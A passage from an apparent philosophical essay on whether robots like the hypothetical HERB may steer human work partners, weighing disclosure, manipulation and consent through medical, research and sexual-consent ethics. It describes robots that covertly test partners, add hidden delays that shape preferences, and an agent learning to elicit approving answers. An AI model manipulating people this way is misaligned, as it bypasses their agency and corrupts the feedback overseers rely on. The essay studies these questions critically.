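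Disclosure can fail this test as well. Klenk argues in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023) that an organization can explain its algorithm manipulatively, for example by choosing a format to make a good impression rather than to help people understand. Suppose the task robot's owner finds that the page raises people's α from 0.4 to 0.7, and hands it out for that reason alone. The page is then another way to get partners to switch. One check is whether the owner would keep handing it out if it lowered α to 0.2.

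This standard is strict with owners because it depends on their motives. Two partners could read the same accurate page, one from an owner who wants them to understand it and one from an owner who only wants to satisfy an inspector, and only the second owner would count as manipulative. The partners can't see the difference and may not care about it. Klenk also accepts that many ordinary sales would count as manipulative, and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. That reply is reasonable, but it means that calling both robots manipulative doesn't help anyone decide which one to switch off.

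The account reverses some verdicts of the hiddenness view. The teaching robot that Tian and colleagues built influenced people covertly, but it was meant to give them a more accurate picture of the arm, which comes close to revealing a reason. When a robot stalls and its owner has explained everything, the influence is open but indifferent.

Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) counts a person's behavior as manipulated if an injustice explains it, whether or not the technology involved has any intentions. This distinguishes the two robots. If the throughput robot's partner has a right not to take on the extra tables unpaid, the robot violates that right by getting them to speed up. Describing the violation on a page doesn't end it, though higher pay or longer breaks might. The judgment therefore depends on a theory of fair work. This fits Sophie Gibert's view, described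 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right.

### Four marks of manipulation by AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might include. It focuses particularly on systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it.

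| Mark | Meaning | Task robot, disclosed | Throughput robot, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person raises the system's reward in training | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning around that effect | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Low | Low |
| Harm | The person would be better off without the influence | None apparent | Sore back, same pay |

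Disclosure lowers covertness for both robots but does not change the other marks. The two robots differ only in harm, which can be judged against the baseline agent. A robot that matched its partner's pace would have left that partner with 20 tables a shift and a healthier back. Carroll and colleagues warn that people will often disagree about which changes are harmful, and that an AI system that never influenced anyone would usually be useless.

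*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. This could happen with the throughput robot, which a regulator who checked only for covertness would approve.

Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think that manipulation probably requires covertness. They call an influence that a person knows about persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if not. Janice is hard to classify under this scheme because she doesn't assent to the guilt trip but could still get on the plane. The scheme's advantage is that it considers how the person responds as well as whether they know. A person can even request the influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. If a partner with a bad back asked HERB to break their habit of lifting with a bent spine, few people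 would object, however persistent HERB was.

### Principles for designers, and profiles of the people they influence

Designers of persuasive technology, meaning devices and software built to change what people do, were debating disclosure long before current AI systems existed. In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999), Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed eight principles. Under one, designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal. Under another, designers must not misinform people. Their "golden rule" is that designers should never try to persuade people of anything they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of.

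Under the exception to disclosure, the task robot's designers could keep quiet about HERB's test disagreements, because telling partners about them would probably spoil the tests and getting tables out safely is an ethical goal. The exception is therefore most useful when steering depends most on partners' ignorance, which is when Susser and colleagues would want disclosure. It helps the throughput robot's owner less. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also ask whether an outcome would be unethical if brought about without the technology, and a foreman who wore people down to the same pace would deserve serious blame.

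The golden rule is a useful check on the throughput robot, because its designers could carry tables with it themselves. One afternoon wouldn't be enough, since the strain builds up over weeks. A fit engineer of 25 might also happily accept a pace that would injure someone of 55. The rule concerns what people end up doing more than how designers get them to do it, so a designer who would gladly turn tables HERB's way could pass the check without considering whether they would like a robot to test how easily they give in.

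*Selecting Effective Means to Any End* (2010), by Maurits Kaptein and Dean Eckles, took up this neglected question of means. It examined persuasion profiles, which record which tactics work on a particular person. A shop's software might find that one customer buys what experts recommend and another buys whatever is about to sell out, and then advertise the same shoes to each of them differently. Kaptein and Eckles pointed out that such a profile isn't tied to any goal, so someone can compile it for one purpose and use it for another. They added that these systems can adapt to people without telling them, and generally work less well when people are told.

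HERB's estimate of α is a persuasion profile with a single entry. Suppose the task robot works with someone for thirty sessions, and the owner then copies the estimate to the throughput robot. The new robot can use it from the first minute to judge how long to hold out. The partner had read an accurate page about the estimate, but the page described only how HERB used it to decide when to insist on facing the door. Method disclosure should therefore cover where else the owner may use what the robot learns. A promise to delete the estimate after the sessions might matter more to the partner than a longer page.

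### What an owner could disclose and what an owner does disclose

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that everyone should be able to know the principles behind a society's basic institutions and accept them as public. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein drew on this to propose a simpler test, that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They recommend the test to private organizations too. They argue in part that officials who couldn't defend a policy to the people it affects fail to respect those people and treat them as tools.

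Disclosure is neither necessary nor sufficient to make steering defensible. The publicity test is hypothetical, so an owner can apply it without telling the partner anything. If the task robot's owner never hands out the page, the steering still passes because the owner could explain the sensor to any partner without embarrassment, but the partner has had no chance to object or to ask for a different robot. The throughput robot's owner does hand out the page, but would still struggle to justify to the partner why the partner should bear the burden.

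Whether a plan passes the test depends largely on what counts as a defense. The throughput robot's owner might say openly that faster work earns more money and that anyone who dislikes it can leave. If saying this is enough, a sufficiently shameless owner will always pass. The test becomes much stronger if partners must be able to reasonably accept the defense, but then publicity alone no longer decides the outcome. A plan can also fail the test and still work on people who know about it. The prosecutor's investigation can persuade a judge who knows how it was designed, yet the prosecutor would have difficulty defending it to that judge as a way of finding out who is guilty.

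Actual disclosure also comes in degrees. Luc Bovens, who wanted people to be able to unmask nudges, distinguished announcing that a kind of influence is used from making each use detectable. The page about HERB does the first by saying that some disagreements are tests. To spot a particular test, a partner would need something more, such as a light that comes on during it.

Some defenders of nudges argue that influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. HERB's owner could also say that HERB has to turn the table one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man going to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

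AI developers have written versions of the publicity test into their rules for language models. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic told them not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. It added that if a model is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counted concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering.

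Anthropic's rule sensibly treats a model's reluctance to disclose its influence as a warning sign, but this works only if the model recognizes that it is influencing someone. A planner that steers people only as a side effect of its reward, like the one in the three-tray simulation, has no attitude toward disclosure, so the warning sign would never appear. The rule also tests only whether a model could disclose its influence, so the user may not learn about it.

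The throughput robot's agenda belongs to its owner, not the robot, so OpenAI's rule about a model's own agenda doesn't settle the case by itself. Anthropic's constitution addresses it more directly. It allows businesses that deploy Claude to restrict what it does for users, but not to turn it against users' basic interests. A robot that followed this rule would have to refuse the owner's instruction if the faster pace was injuring its partner, even after the partner had read the page.

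### Who answers for disclosed steering

If disclosure ends manipulation, the person being steered seems to acquire a duty to pay attention. Klenk gives the example of a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride. On the hiddenness view, the salesman manipulates the buyer only if the buyer misses the trick, although the salesman does the same thing either way. The view also suggests that buyers who can see through such tricks ought to do so, which puts some of the blame on the victims. Governments may then choose to educate the public rather than restrain the salesmen, because education is politically easier.

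Disclosure may not make steering legitimate, partly because a person can know about an influence without being able to resist it. The throughput robot's partner has to resist at every stall of every shift, while the robot loses little by trying again. If the partner gives in on the eighth attempt, it would be strange to say they chose the sore back that results.

The partner's knowledge also does not reduce the owner's responsibility. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, even systems that behave unpredictably. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander hold designers responsible for every outcome they could reasonably have predicted. The throughput robot's owner predicted the faster pace in writing, so the page is evidence against the owner.

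Some responsibility does pass to the partner, though, and should. Suppose the task robot's partner has read about the sensor, could work with a human colleague instead without penalty, and goes along with HERB. They are then partly responsible for the habit. If they later turn tables the same way with colleagues who have no sensor to point at the door, those colleagues can fairly expect them to notice. The throughput robot's partner read an equally accurate page, but would take on a similar share of the responsibility only if they could also slow the robot down, or work without it, without losing their pay.

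## Whether consent is possible while the work is going on

Someone might keep carrying tables with HERB, knowing that it is steering them. Whether they have agreed to the steering depends on what consent involves and whether a person can give it while carrying a table.

### What it takes to give permission

The theory of informed consent developed in medicine and research on human subjects. Most accounts break it into five elements: the doctor discloses what the treatment involves, and the patient understands it, acts voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, report wide agreement on this list but reject it as a definition. They think it reflects malpractice law's focus on what doctors have to tell patients. A physician who already knows all about a procedure can give informed consent to undergo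 it without being told anything.

On one account, a person gives informed consent when they intentionally authorize someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free from other people's control. Authorizing is more than going along, since a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't given permission for it. A person who authorizes something uses their own authority to give someone else the right to act, and takes on some responsibility for what follows. They can authorize a single procedure or give broader permission within general guidelines.

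"Informed consent" can also mean whatever satisfies an institution's rules. In an example from Faden and Beauchamp, a 19-year-old thinks hard about giving her twin a kidney and agrees to it, but her state sets the age of consent to surgery at 21. She has authorized the operation, though not in a way the law recognizes. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form could count as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient didn't. HERB's owner could easily collect such signatures without any partner having authorized anything.

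In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill describe consent as waiving, for a specific purpose, some of the obligations, prohibitions and rights that would otherwise stand in the way of an action. They argue that consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always better. *Advance research directives*, an article on agreeing to research ahead of time, uses a similar view to separate whether consent is valid from how much the person understands. It adds that consent affects third parties. If the partner has agreed to HERB's test disagreements, a supervisor who sees the robot refusing to move has no duty to step in.

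On the waiver view, the owner first has to work out which norms HERB would otherwise breach. HERB needs no permission to turn a table its own way, since any partner has to turn it some way. It arguably does need permission to stage disagreements as tests, to record how readily someone gives in, and to set out to change a habit that the person will take home. A waiver covering those three things could be short, and a partner could grant it without understanding the planner. The weakness of this view is that people disagree about the norms, and an owner who thinks that bosses have always shaped their workers' habits will see nothing to waive.

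### Choices too fast to decide on

Suppose HERB and its partner carry 20 tables a session for 30 sessions, and HERB makes three steering choices per table. That is 1,800 choices. Asking permission for each one would take five hours at ten seconds a question, and it would also spoil HERB's tests. With the teaching arm that Tian and colleagues built, it isn't clear what would count as a single choice, because the arm continuously blended its commands with the person's.

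Could the person's movements count as consent? In *When Consent Doesn't Work*, Hyams (2011) describes consent as an intentional act by someone who knows that it will count as consent. Staying silent can be such an act, as when a chairperson asks for objections to a proposal and the members agree to it by not speaking. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), John Simmons adds that such tacit consent requires a clear choice made without coercion.

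A person who turns the table after HERB's second refusal doesn't meet these conditions. Nobody told them that turning it would mean agreeing to be steered, and the table wouldn't have moved otherwise. Designers may still be tempted to count the turn as agreement, because HERB already records every switch and switching looks much like agreeing.

Competence is also a problem in fast work, even though the partner is a healthy adult. Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a task, so a person can be competent to decide one thing and not another, or competent in the morning but not in the afternoon. Someone backing through a doorway while carrying half the weight of a table is competent to say "left a bit", but is in no state to decide whether the owner may keep a record of their stubbornness. The standard for competence also rises with the stakes. In Hyams's example, a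 little girl can agree to buy a chocolate mouse, but her agreement to surgery may count for nothing without her parents' agreement. If HERB has time to ask a quick question during a lift, the question should be only about that lift.

All of this concerns consent given during the lift. A person can also decide before the lift starts, which makes the speed of later choices matter much less. Faden and Beauchamp even allow that a patient could authorize a doctor to make every decision about their treatment.

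### A policy nobody can describe yet

Someone deciding beforehand whether to consent needs to know what they are agreeing to. HERB's rule for holding out is easy to explain, but its effect on a particular person depends on how they react. If the five values of α that HERB starts with were equally common, and HERB held out for up to three disagreements with everybody, about 69% of people would switch. The owner can tell a new partner this figure but can't say whether that partner will switch.

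The Overcooked agent is harder to describe, because it learned to choose first during training and no one wrote the rule down. An agent that keeps learning during the work is even harder to describe, because the policy it will follow in session twenty doesn't yet exist in session one.

*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) considers a more extreme version of this problem in medicine, where patients take a drug such as psilocybin as part of their treatment. It relies on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which a person can't imagine until they have had it, and which changes the values they would use to judge it. Paul's example is an offer to become a vampire. Someone who loves sunbathing might find sunbathing repugnant after the change, and hearing that no vampire has ever regretted it helps less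 than one might expect.

Jacobs distinguishes two purposes of informed consent, which are to stop doctors from doing things to patients without permission and to help patients choose what suits their own values. Jacobs concludes that better preparation might be enough for the first purpose but can't achieve the second, because the patient can't know what the experience will be like or which values they will hold after it.

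Learning to turn a table clockwise is unlike becoming a vampire, since most people can imagine it, but Jacobs's distinction is still useful in mild cases. A partner who can't tell what habits they will end up with can give HERB permission to try, as long as they realize that they can't tell. They are less able to judge whether it will suit them. The throughput robot is a more serious case. After some months, a worker might take pride in a pace they would once have refused. This pride would be real, but it wouldn't show that they had been right to agree.

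Under a standard that Jacobs describes, the partner needs to understand only what is material to the decision. A patient, for example, needs to know about a risk of infertility but not the gauge of the needle. Similarly, HERB's partner needs to know about the pace of work, the strain on the back and the uses of the record, but not the weights of a neural network. Hyams asks whether farmers' consent to buying maize seeds still counts if the company doesn't mention that the seeds will ruin the soil within five years. An owner who describes the faster pace in detail but leaves out the sore back has done much the same thing as that company.

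A designer who can't describe a learned policy can still put limits on it. Ordinary software wrapped around the planner could stop HERB from refusing more than three times per table, from going faster than a speed the partner has chosen, or from steering at all on stairs. These limits hold whatever HERB learns, so the owner can state them truthfully in session one. Tighter limits give the partner more information, and a very loose one, such as a cap at a sprinter's speed, would be useless to them.

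The wording also matters. Jacobs points out that agreeing to a treatment under one description isn't agreeing to it under every other, and a blunter or more vivid description might get a different answer. For example, "this robot adapts to you" and "this robot tests how easily you give in" both describe HERB accurately, but a partner who said yes to the first might well have said no to the second.

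### When refusing costs the job

Warehouses assign people to work with robots much as they assign them to forklifts. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a warning from an ethical framework for manufacturing about the "illusion of informed consent", in which workers formally agree to work alongside robots without understanding the implications. Better explanations would help with that, but not with the situation of a worker who understands the implications and can't afford to refuse.

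Almost everyone accepts that consent fails when someone extracts it with a threat of violence. Much else is disputed, and Hyams collects some of the test cases. If I push you down a hole and you agree to pay me a million pounds for a rope, you plausibly owe me nothing. David Hume imagined a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the ocean, and thought it absurd to say that he accepts the captain's authority by staying. Some philosophers hold that consent fails whenever a person has no acceptable alternative, even if nobody has wronged them.

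If consent were valid only when a person was wholly free to refuse, many ordinary commercial agreements would be invalid. Jacobs notes that two supermarket chains control about 70% of the food market in Australia, so a supplier who faces losing a contract may agree to a steep price cut without being wholly free to refuse. We still treat that agreement as valid. A worker assigned to a robot that steers how they adapt is less free to refuse than this supplier, but freer than Hume's passenger.

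Under two principles Hyams offers, a person who violates someone's rights, or threatens to, should not gain by it, and the victim should not lose by it. Consent transfers rights, so we have to treat it as void if a violation or the threat of one brought it about. Otherwise the wrongdoer would gain new rights.

Suppose the throughput robot's owner says that anyone who doesn't agree to the steering will lose their job. If the worker has a right not to lose the job over this, the owner is threatening to violate that right, and the worker's signed consent is not valid. If the worker has no such right, these two principles don't invalidate the consent, and an objection would need another basis, such as the lack of any acceptable alternative. So whether the worker's consent is valid may depend on what rights workers have against dismissal.

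The principles also apply to profits. Hyams argues that a thief who takes an idle fishing boat has to give up the catch, even though the boat's owner would never have caught those fish. By the same reasoning, an employer who got the signature through an illegitimate threat shouldn't keep the profit from four extra tables a shift, even if the worker's back recovers completely.

Hyams rejects the explanation that people under pressure need protection because they choose badly. Someone with few options is no more likely to misjudge them than anyone else, and a worker who signs because the rent is due may be choosing sensibly. If something is wrong with the worker's consent, the reason must be how the options came to be so poor.

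Steering does not itself penalize workers who refuse it. The employer decides what they lose by refusing, and could offer the same pay for working with a human colleague or with the baseline agent. But workers would have to be able to take up that offer in practice. Blocking one's boss on social media takes two clicks, yet Im, Dimond and colleagues (2021) mention in *Yes* that people still find it hard.

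### Preferences that the steering produced

If an owner lets HERB steer for thirty sessions before asking the partner whether they would like it to continue, the steering may have influenced the partner's answer.

Richard Pettigrew (2026), in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, imagines a host who offers a guest an ornament because the host always wants other people to have what they want. The host grew up in a family that punished them whenever they sought anything for themselves. Pettigrew thinks that a guest who takes the ornament acts wrongly, though less so than if the host had not offered it. The preference is genuine and there is nothing wrong with generosity, so the problem must be how the preference formed. It can't just be that other people influenced the preference, because that is true of nearly all preferences.

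Pettigrew argues that the precise mechanism matters. The host came to want what the family demanded because wanting it was safer than pretending to. In another example, a patient agrees to a risky operation after a lifetime of films, lessons and parental advice teaching that a life without work has no value. Pettigrew contrasts these cases with Holt, who never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from a partner and a society that penalizes the childless. While raising the child, Holt comes to see imaginative games that once looked dull as part of forming a bond, and starts to value being a parent. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective.

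The pressure was unjust in all three cases, but Holt formed the new preference by paying close attention to the thing itself. Punishment leaves people little room to make up their own minds. A one-sided education may leave them that room, but it withholds the alternatives they would need to think with. Forced contact with something leaves them more room to decide and more alternatives to consider.

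Suppose Ana and Ben have each spent thirty sessions with HERB, and both tell the owner they want the steering to continue. HERB openly resisted Ana's way of turning the table. While carrying tables HERB's way, she noticed that they went through the doorway straighter and hit the frame less often, and she came to like doing it that way. HERB did the same with Ben, but also moved a little more slowly whenever he turned the table his own way. He never noticed the delay, but his way began to feel clumsy, and he dropped it.

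Ana is in roughly Holt's position, and her yes is a good reason to carry on. Ben's position partly resembles the host's, because HERB penalized the alternative, and the patient's, because the delay misled him about which turn was better. His yes is mostly evidence to the owner that the delay worked. An agent whose reward depends on its partner's approval could learn to elicit answers like Ben's even if nobody planned it.

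This stretches Pettigrew's argument. Pettigrew's cases concern strong social pressure that arises from injustice, and Pettigrew expressly sets aside pressure that is not social or not unjust. The pressure from a slightly slow table is neither strong nor, on the face of it, social. One reason to extend the argument anyway is that Pettigrew's explanation relies on the room and resources people have for making up their own minds, and Ben was short of resources whether or not anyone treated him unjustly. But the argument might then cover too much. A badly laid out kitchen also makes some ways of cooking awkward, and few people would say this undermines the cook's later choices.

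Unlike HERB, the kitchen wasn't designed to change the cook's mind, and the cook can see where the stove is. These differences seem enough to discount Ben's answer, at least until someone tells him about the delay. The throughput robot is a less strained example, because an employer backs it, the pressure lasts all day, and if the extra work is unfair, the pressure is also unjust.

To check Ben's answer, the owner could tell him about the delay, have him carry tables for a few sessions with a robot that moves at the same speed either way, and ask again. If he changes his mind, the hidden delay produced his first answer. If he doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, since people also come to prefer an option just because they chose it earlier. Pettigrew lists this among the ordinary ways preferences form.

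### What consent can't make right

Some acts may be wrong even when the consent to them is free and well informed. Hyams calls these limits on consent substantive, and distinguishes them from procedural limits, which concern the circumstances in which a person consents. Common examples are agreeing to torture or to death, and German courts tried a man whose victim had been willing to be eaten. Simmons holds that consent is binding only if its content is acceptable, and notes that most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave.

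Carrying tables is far removed from slavery, but the slavery example suggests a limit for steering, that a partner shouldn't be able to sign away the power to withdraw. An agreement that lets the throughput robot keep pushing after its partner asks it to stop would take away that power, however much disclosure came with it.

Physical harm is more contested. Hyams thinks that paternalism, or protecting people from their own bad decisions, explains substantive limits on consent fairly well. People who dislike paternalism will therefore draw those limits narrowly and let a worker accept a sore back for higher wages, as many already do. The throughput robot's partner isn't offered that trade, because the pay stays the same.

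### Consenting to a practice

People can consent to influence without being able to foresee it and think it over, as they do when they agree to a boxing lesson. Sparring partners feint, and an announced feint is useless. A tango leader shifts the other dancer's weight faster than they could discuss it. A tennis coach sets out to change a pupil's habits, and sometimes their tastes. In a jazz trio, the drummer can push the other two into something none of them had planned. Hardly anyone thinks these people ought to ask before each move.

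People don't need to approve each act in advance when everyone involved has agreed to a practice. Simmons allows that people can consent through a series of acts, such as actively taking part in what a group does. Jacobs quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent turns "a battery into a football tackle". Footballers don't approve each tackle in advance, but they accept tackles of a known kind, within rules they have learned, in a game they can leave.

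This answers the problem of speed well and the problem of unpredictability fairly well. HERB's test disagreements are much like feints. A partner can agree to them in advance without knowing which disagreements will be tests, much as some research volunteers agree to be misled. But the partner has to know how far the tests can go and how to stop them.

MediaCommons' *Safety Tools and Consent Mechanics* explains that in live-action role-play, a character's fear or anger can "bleed" into the player's own feelings. Since the 1990s, groups around the world have therefore developed "consent mechanics" for discussing, inside and outside the game, what players will accept. Nguyen and Ruberg (2020), in *Challenges of Designing Consent*, use the same term for features that let video game players agree to an experience or leave it. Bleed is a closer parallel to HERB than a bruise is, because people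 also keep the habit of turning tables clockwise when they go home.

HERB still differs from a sparring partner in important ways. Most people who walk into a boxing gym have some idea of what boxing is, but a new warehouse worker has no idea what steering robots normally do, because there is no established practice. The owner would have to spell out the limits and preferably demonstrate them. A gym's rules also don't change overnight, whereas a software update could lead HERB to steer its partner's pace as well as the turn. That would be a new practice, which the partner never joined.

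Withdrawing partway through can also be physically difficult. Someone halfway up a staircase with a table can't stop as a boxer can, by stepping back and dropping their hands. HERB would need to be able to take the weight and stand still while its partner let go. This is as much a mechanical problem as an ethical one, and it has to be solved before anyone can describe withdrawing as easy.

The reply is less convincing for the throughput robot. People generally spar because they want to get better at boxing, and they can leave when they have had enough. The throughput robot's partner is more like a paid sparring partner whose manager ignores their signals to stop.

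### Consent as something people keep giving

Researchers in human-computer interaction have taken a more demanding model from sexual ethics. Affirmative consent means asking for and getting an enthusiastic yes before doing something with another person. Silence or a lack of resistance doesn't count. Antioch College in the United States wrote the idea into its rules in 1991. Im and colleagues apply it to social media, and say consent should be voluntary, informed, "revertible" (people can withdraw it at any time), specific (a yes to one thing isn't a yes to the next) and "unburdensome" (saying no is never such a burden that people say yes instead).

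HERB does worst on the last of these, because it finds out whether its partner will agree by penalizing disagreement. With the invented payoffs used earlier, if the partner holds out three times, the value the team gets from the job falls by about 14%.

Because people are often unsure what they want, Im and colleagues recommend checking now and then for signs that a person is still willing, including how actively they are taking part. This is difficult in the table task because the steering affects how people take part. A partner who turns the table without hesitation may be happy to do so or may have given up. The table's movement doesn't show which, so HERB needs another source of information, such as asking the partner between lifts.

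Im and colleagues acknowledge that asking for consent everywhere would place an extreme burden on users, and they suggest that systems ask periodically. Asking once every five sessions would mean six questions over the thirty sessions, instead of the 1,800 needed to ask about every choice.

Enthusiasm is probably too much to ask for in a warehouse, since few workers were enthusiastic about carrying tables even before the robot came. Willingness might be enough. But the requirement of enthusiasm is meant to catch people who say yes because someone has power over them, and a warehouse has many such people. An employer who drops the requirement should therefore replace it with another safeguard, such as letting workers refuse without their supervisor finding out. Im and colleagues also say that their framework works better for dealings between people than for a person's relation to an object.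 HERB is an object that acts on an employer's behalf, so it isn't clear which of these cases applies.

*What Can HCI Learn from Sexual Consent?* (Strengers, Sadowski and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to HERB because it deals with technology that involves the body. It takes a popular model of sexual consent, under which consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific, and applies it to physical games, persuasive smart devices and intimate devices with human features. Two of the researchers argue in an opinion piece, summarized in *How sexual consent can help us design better technology* (Nickels, 2021), that technology companies should stop relying on a single yes or no at sign-up. They recommend practices from the BDSM community, where people agree on soft and hard limits beforehand, use safewords or traffic-light colors during the activity, and look after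 each other afterward.

These practices would suit a table-carrying robot like HERB well. A partner could set a hard limit of no steering on stairs and a soft limit on pace. During the lift, "yellow" would stop HERB from staging tests, and "red" would make it take the weight and hold still. After the session, HERB or a supervisor could go over which disagreements had been tests. The safeword handles the problem of speed better than a request for permission could, because the partner has done the thinking in advance and can say the word in a fraction of a second.

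A safeword only helps someone who notices that there is something to stop. Ana could have said "yellow" at any time, but Ben never felt the delay, so he would have had no reason to say it.

### What better design could fix

Two of the difficulties would remain even if the owner were decent. HERB makes steering choices too quickly for anyone to weigh each one, so people always have to authorize something larger, such as a session, a practice or a set of limits. Nobody can fully understand beforehand how a learning agent will affect them personally, because that depends partly on reactions they haven't had yet. A partner can understand the limits, which is enough to give permission. But if the steering changes what the partner values, this permission can't guarantee that the result will suit them, and the steering will already have influenced any answer they give when asked afterwards.

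The other failures come from people's decisions. Owners choose whether to mention the tests, whether to ask their questions over coffee or in a doorway, and whether to treat a turn of the table as a yes. Designers can leave out hidden costs like the one that changed Ben's mind. Voluntariness can be repaired too, but it is the most expensive condition to repair because somebody has to pay for the human colleague or the slower robot.

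With those changes, even the throughput robot's partner could consent to a faster pace, as people consent to piecework or marathon training. Some partners would probably accept if they were offered better pay, an honest account of the strain and a way to slow the robot down. Others would refuse and keep moving 20 tables a shift, which may be why the owner hasn't offered them the choice.

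## Consent given once, in advance

An owner can ask for consent to steering once, before the first lift. The owner explains what HERB will try to do, the partner signs, and HERB makes its 1,800 steering choices over thirty sessions without asking again. Advance consent lets partners decide when they aren't lifting anything. But the owner has to specify on a single page what HERB may do, for how long, within what limits, and how the partner can end it. HERB may also still be learning when the partner signs.

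### How much one signature can cover

Biobanks store blood and tissue for research that nobody has planned yet. Researchers can't tell donors about every study beforehand, and going back to them each time is a heavy burden. *‘It is an entrustment’*, an article on genomic research in sub-Saharan Africa, compares kinds of consent. Specific consent lets researchers use a sample only in studies they foresaw when the donor agreed. Blanket consent lets them use it for anything. Under broad consent, which falls between these, the donor agrees once to studies of kinds not yet known, on condition that someone oversees the research.

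For HERB, blanket consent would read "the robot may influence you in any way that helps the business". Broad consent might read "the robot may influence how you turn tables, by methods that the safety committee has approved". Specific consent would name the method, for example "the robot may refuse to turn a table your way up to three times".

The case for broad consent is mostly practical. According to *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*, people involved in research in Malawi and South Africa preferred it to specific consent. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* reports the main objection, which is that donors who don't know how researchers will use their samples may be unable to decide in line with their own values. For example, a donor who would gladly support cancer research might strongly object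 to helping develop a weapon.

This objection is stronger for steering, because steering changes the partner, while a stored sample can change without changing the donor. A donor who regrets agreeing can ask the biobank to destroy what is left of the sample, but nobody can remove a physical habit the partner has learned. American research rules make a similar distinction. Maloy and Bass (2020) explain in *Understanding Broad Consent* that the rules have recognized broad consent since 2019, but only for storing and reusing identifiable information and samples. By analogy, broad consent might cover what the owner does with HERB's record of a partner's stubbornness, but it is a poor precedent for letting HERB do new things to the partner.

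Broad consent also depends on oversight, such as a research ethics committee, which a warehouse doesn't have. An owner who promises approval by a "safety committee" of two managers is asking for something close to blanket consent. In *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach*, even people who worked with Malaysian biobanks confused the two. They all said they used broad consent, but described something closer to blanket consent.

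### Agreeing to be misled

Specific consent raises a separate problem for HERB's test disagreements, which stop working if the partner can recognize them. Psychologists face the same difficulty when an experiment depends on people not knowing what it is about. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, recommend "authorized deception". Before people volunteer, researchers tell them in the consent form that parts of the study are deliberately misdescribed, that an independent ethics committee has checked the description of the main risks and benefits, and that everything will be explained at the end. They don't learn beforehand which parts are false, but they can refuse to take part on those terms.

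Martin and Katz (2010) tested whether warning participants about deception spoils a study's results. They told 40 people that they were trying out a new painkilling cream, which was really a moisturizer. Half of the participants had read and heard the warning. During the first trials, the experimenters secretly turned down the heat on skin treated with the cream, so that people learned to expect relief from it. They then applied the same heat to skin treated with this cream and to skin treated with one labeled as a control. The warning did not affect the placebo effect.

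The fake painkiller lowered pain by 1.05 points out of 10 among people who had received the warning and by 1.40 among the others, a difference that was not significant. Nine of the 20 warned participants wondered at some point whether the drug was real, as did seven of the 20 others. With groups this small, the result is only mildly reassuring. A 95% interval for the warning's effect, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 0.9 points more pain relief to about 1.6 points less, and a loss of 1.6 points would be larger than the whole effect in the unwarned group. The experiment shows that a placebo can still work after a warning, but it doesn't rule out that the warning weakens the effect.

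By contrast, Kube (2020), in *Deceptive and nondeceptive placebos to reduce pain*, found that a placebo reduced the pain healthy volunteers reported when they believed it was a drug, but not when they knew it was a placebo. So people may respond very differently to being told "we will mislead you about something" than to being told what the trick is. That is encouraging for HERB, because the only thing its tests need the partner to be unsure about is which disagreements are tests.

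Nobody dropped out of Martin and Katz's experiment on reading the warning. The same was true of a similar placebo study of 78 people, some healthy and some with the chronic pain condition fibromyalgia. Goo, Frangos and colleagues (2020) followed up that study in *Attitudes and Perceptions Toward Authorized Deception*. Of the 47 people whose survey answers they analyzed, 87% said they would probably or definitely have taken part even if they had known exactly how the researchers would mislead them. Among the patients, 44% said "definitely", compared with 81% of the healthy volunteers. However, these people had already volunteered for a paid study, and those who resented the deception may not have returned the survey.

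People also tended to approve of however they had been treated. In Martin and Katz's experiment, 19 of the 20 people who were warned were glad of it or didn't mind it, and 17 of the 20 who weren't warned didn't wish they had been. An owner who surveys HERB's partners afterwards should therefore expect a favorable answer almost regardless of what the agreement said.

A more awkward finding for HERB is that people try to work out how they are being misled. Of the participants who answered Goo and colleagues' question about this, 62% had tried, and about half of those guessed correctly. Those participants had two visits in which to guess, while HERB's partner has thirty sessions.

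Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, welcomes authorized deception but thinks that agreeing to unspecified deception is not enough. Um suggests naming the domain in which the deception may happen. Poker players accept that others will bluff about their cards, but not that someone will hide an extra card. HERB's owner could likewise say that HERB may mislead the partner only about why it is disagreeing.

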